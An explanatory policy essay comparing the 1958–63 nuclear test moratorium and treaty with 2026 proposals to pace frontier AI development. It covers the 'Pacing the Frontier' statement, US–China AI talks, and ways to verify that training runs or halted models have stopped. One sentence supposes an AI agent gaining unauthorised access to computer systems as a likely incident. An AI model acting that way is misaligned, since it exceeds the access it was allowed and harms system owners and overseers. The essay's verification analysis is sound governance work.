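The moratorium survived a change of US president. John F. Kennedy had no legal duty to continue it when he took office in January 1961, but he did, and he sent his negotiators back to Geneva. Nikita Khrushchev, who had led the Soviet Union since before the moratorium began, ended it. His government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet government must have begun preparing while negotiations were still going on.

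The Soviet government cited the Berlin crisis and France's nuclear tests as reasons for resuming its own tests. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. If "somebody else" in the Soviet promise included France, the promise expired with that explosion. But the three powers held off testing for another 18 months, so testing by a weaker outsider did not immediately end the moratorium.

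Testing by an equal rival had a much faster effect. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, and atmospheric tests the following April. Kennedy's promise, like Eisenhower's, had depended on the Soviet Union not testing.

### What the 1963 treaty changed

The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect that October.

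| | Moratorium, 1958–61 | Treaty of 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Separate public promises, which any government could drop | A treaty of unlimited duration |
| Scope | All nuclear tests | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Verification | Each government's own instruments | Each government's own instruments |
| Leaving | At any time | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests |

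Neither the moratorium nor the treaty provided for inspectors, but cheating was harder under the treaty because it mostly covered tests that could be detected from abroad. Instruments outside a country could usually detect an explosion in the air, in space or under water, but could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 it asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The negotiators resolved the dispute by leaving most underground tests out of the treaty.

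The United States had suggested a partial ban years earlier. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1960) presented a plan to end tests in every environment "that can now be effectively controlled".

Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, less than a year after Kennedy's death, and their successors kept to the 1963 test ban treaty. It bound them more firmly than the moratorium would have, because leaving legally required a reason and three months' notice. The Soviet Union had given only a day or two of warning before it resumed testing in 1961. But a government could still withdraw from the treaty without the others' consent.

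The treaty had considerable limits. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over a thousand more tests underground. France and China never signed it, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main American AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

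The signatories think AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They also say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says they asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

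The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

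Others saw more urgency. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a rapid acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

The statement does not bind any company. It also concerns the pace of AI research more than the sale of finished models. Governments could fully carry out the request by limiting how companies use AI to build better AI, and still leave each company free to decide what to release.

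### The US-China dialogue

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts. They differ mainly in that the White House uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

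The incident channel needs more work before it can operate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computer systems in either country.

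The attack on Hugging Face might therefore lead to a call between the two governments, but the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra probably would not, because OpenAI found the model's faults in internal tests. The news would be China's only way to learn that an American company had withheld a dangerous model, and China would have no right to see the test results.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both countries came to trust the same tests, they could later use them to decide which models to withhold. But Bessent spoke only of sharing methods, and neither government has promised to act on a bad result.

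Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

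On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that week, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

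None of this obliges either country to withhold a model. The two governments have not gone as far as the nuclear powers had by the autumn of 1958, when each had said publicly what it would stop doing and on what condition. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

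The US government would also have trouble keeping a promise about releases. A treaty binds states, which have to use their own laws to bind their companies. Kennedy could stop nuclear tests because the government owned the bombs. To stop a company from releasing a model to Americans, a president would first need a new power from Congress.

### How to verify that a large training run has stopped

Each government would also want proof that the other was complying. This proof is easiest to obtain for large training runs, because they need so much equipment. Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁷ computing operations to train, and an advanced chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about nine and a half months. With only 5,000 chips hidden from inspectors, a developer would need almost 16 years for the same run.

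An inspecting country could begin by counting chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so it could compare production and sales records with the chips it finds in declared data centres. It could also look for undeclared data centres. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 of them use 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

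Electricity use shows that the chips are working but may not show what they are doing. A company could claim that a busy data centre was answering customers' questions when it was training a new model. Inspectors could check that the power was off if the agreement required every large data centre to shut down, but governments are unlikely to accept that, since businesses use the same chips for ordinary work. Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish permitted work from training without learning the company's secrets.

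Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in its memory, in a form that reveals nothing by itself. The developer would keep records of its training runs. An inspector would later pick some chips at random and ask the developer to show which run had produced each snapshot. The inspector could also repeat parts of that run to check that the records were genuine.

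Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a country used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held a snapshot of the run, a random sample of 300 declared chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

The method works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so Shavit's plan depends on tracking them from the factory. Some of the plan's technical problems, such as proving that a training record is authentic, still needed research when he published it. Chips have also become harder to count. Bessent says China is building its own chip industry, so a count based on American exports would miss part of its supply. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, so an agreement between the two countries would have to cover chips in third countries. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16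 November.

### How to verify that nobody is using a finished model

A finished model is far easier to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight advanced chips might be enough to run it. An inspector could watch a company delete its copy and still not know whether another existed.

Chinese officials would notice if OpenAI started selling GPT-6.1 Astra under that name, and they could test it like any other customer. But OpenAI could also give the model to a few clients privately, sell it under another name or use it in its own research. Governments worried about military use or automated AI research would care most about the uses that are hardest to detect.

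A digital fingerprint of the halted model would help only a little, because any further training changes the parameters and therefore the fingerprint. An inspector would need a rule for when a retrained version counts as a new model, and access to the company's training records to apply it.

Another approach is to check what the chips are running. A monitoring device could record a sample of the data going in and out of a server. Inspectors could then run the recorded inputs through a model the company had declared and see whether the outputs matched. If they did not, the server might be running something else.

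Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues examined methods for checking compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Under one rule they considered, countries would widely deploy a powerful model only after evaluating its risks and finding them manageable. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance protected whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still catch a violation.

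They also warned that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Their study covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, such as a service with many millions of users. A company or army running a halted model on one server would be well below that scale. The three methods that rely on people might work better in that case, since an engineer who knows about a secret copy can report it no matter how few chips it needs.

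The negotiators of the 1963 test ban prohibited the tests they could detect. A comparable AI agreement would limit large training runs and public launches but leave private use of finished models largely unrestricted. It would keep a halted model off the market in both the US and China, but it would not stop a developer from using that model to build its next one.

### Would a national stop give away the lead?

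A common objection to any national stop is that it would help less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can draw level. Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks.

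The moratorium provides some support for this view. The Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests while its diplomats were still negotiating, and the United States, caught unprepared, needed seven months after the first Soviet explosion to resume testing in the atmosphere. But the United States kept its overall lead, with several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1961.

Others reply that a country far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Dario Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracies could gain a buffer by denying advanced chips to authoritarian states, and could use it to build AI more carefully. Bessent's remark that China is "probably many years behind" in making chips suggests the buffer could be large, although he was defending his own government's policy. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models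 trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks suggests it is much smaller.

How much a stop would shorten the American lead depends on which activities the developers stop. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and pause all training for three months. If Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the lead falls to three months, and a second pause of the same length would eliminate it. If half of Chinese progress comes from studying and copying American products, that progress may slow when new American products stop appearing, in which case the lead would fall only to about four and a half months. If the Americans withhold a finished model but continue training, their technical lead may not shrink at all, though they will lose sales.

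OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the last case, since the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra and still had a competitive flagship on sale by November. This is evidence that a developer can stop briefly without losing its position, but it is little evidence about the effects of a year-long stop.

The reply is therefore fairly persuasive for release halts and short pauses, but weaker for long ones. It also complicates diplomacy, because Amodei's buffer depends on keeping advanced chips from China. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions of 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. China has little reason to join a pause that would preserve an American lead, but lifting the restrictions to win China's agreement would leave the United States with less of a lead to fall back on if China cheated.
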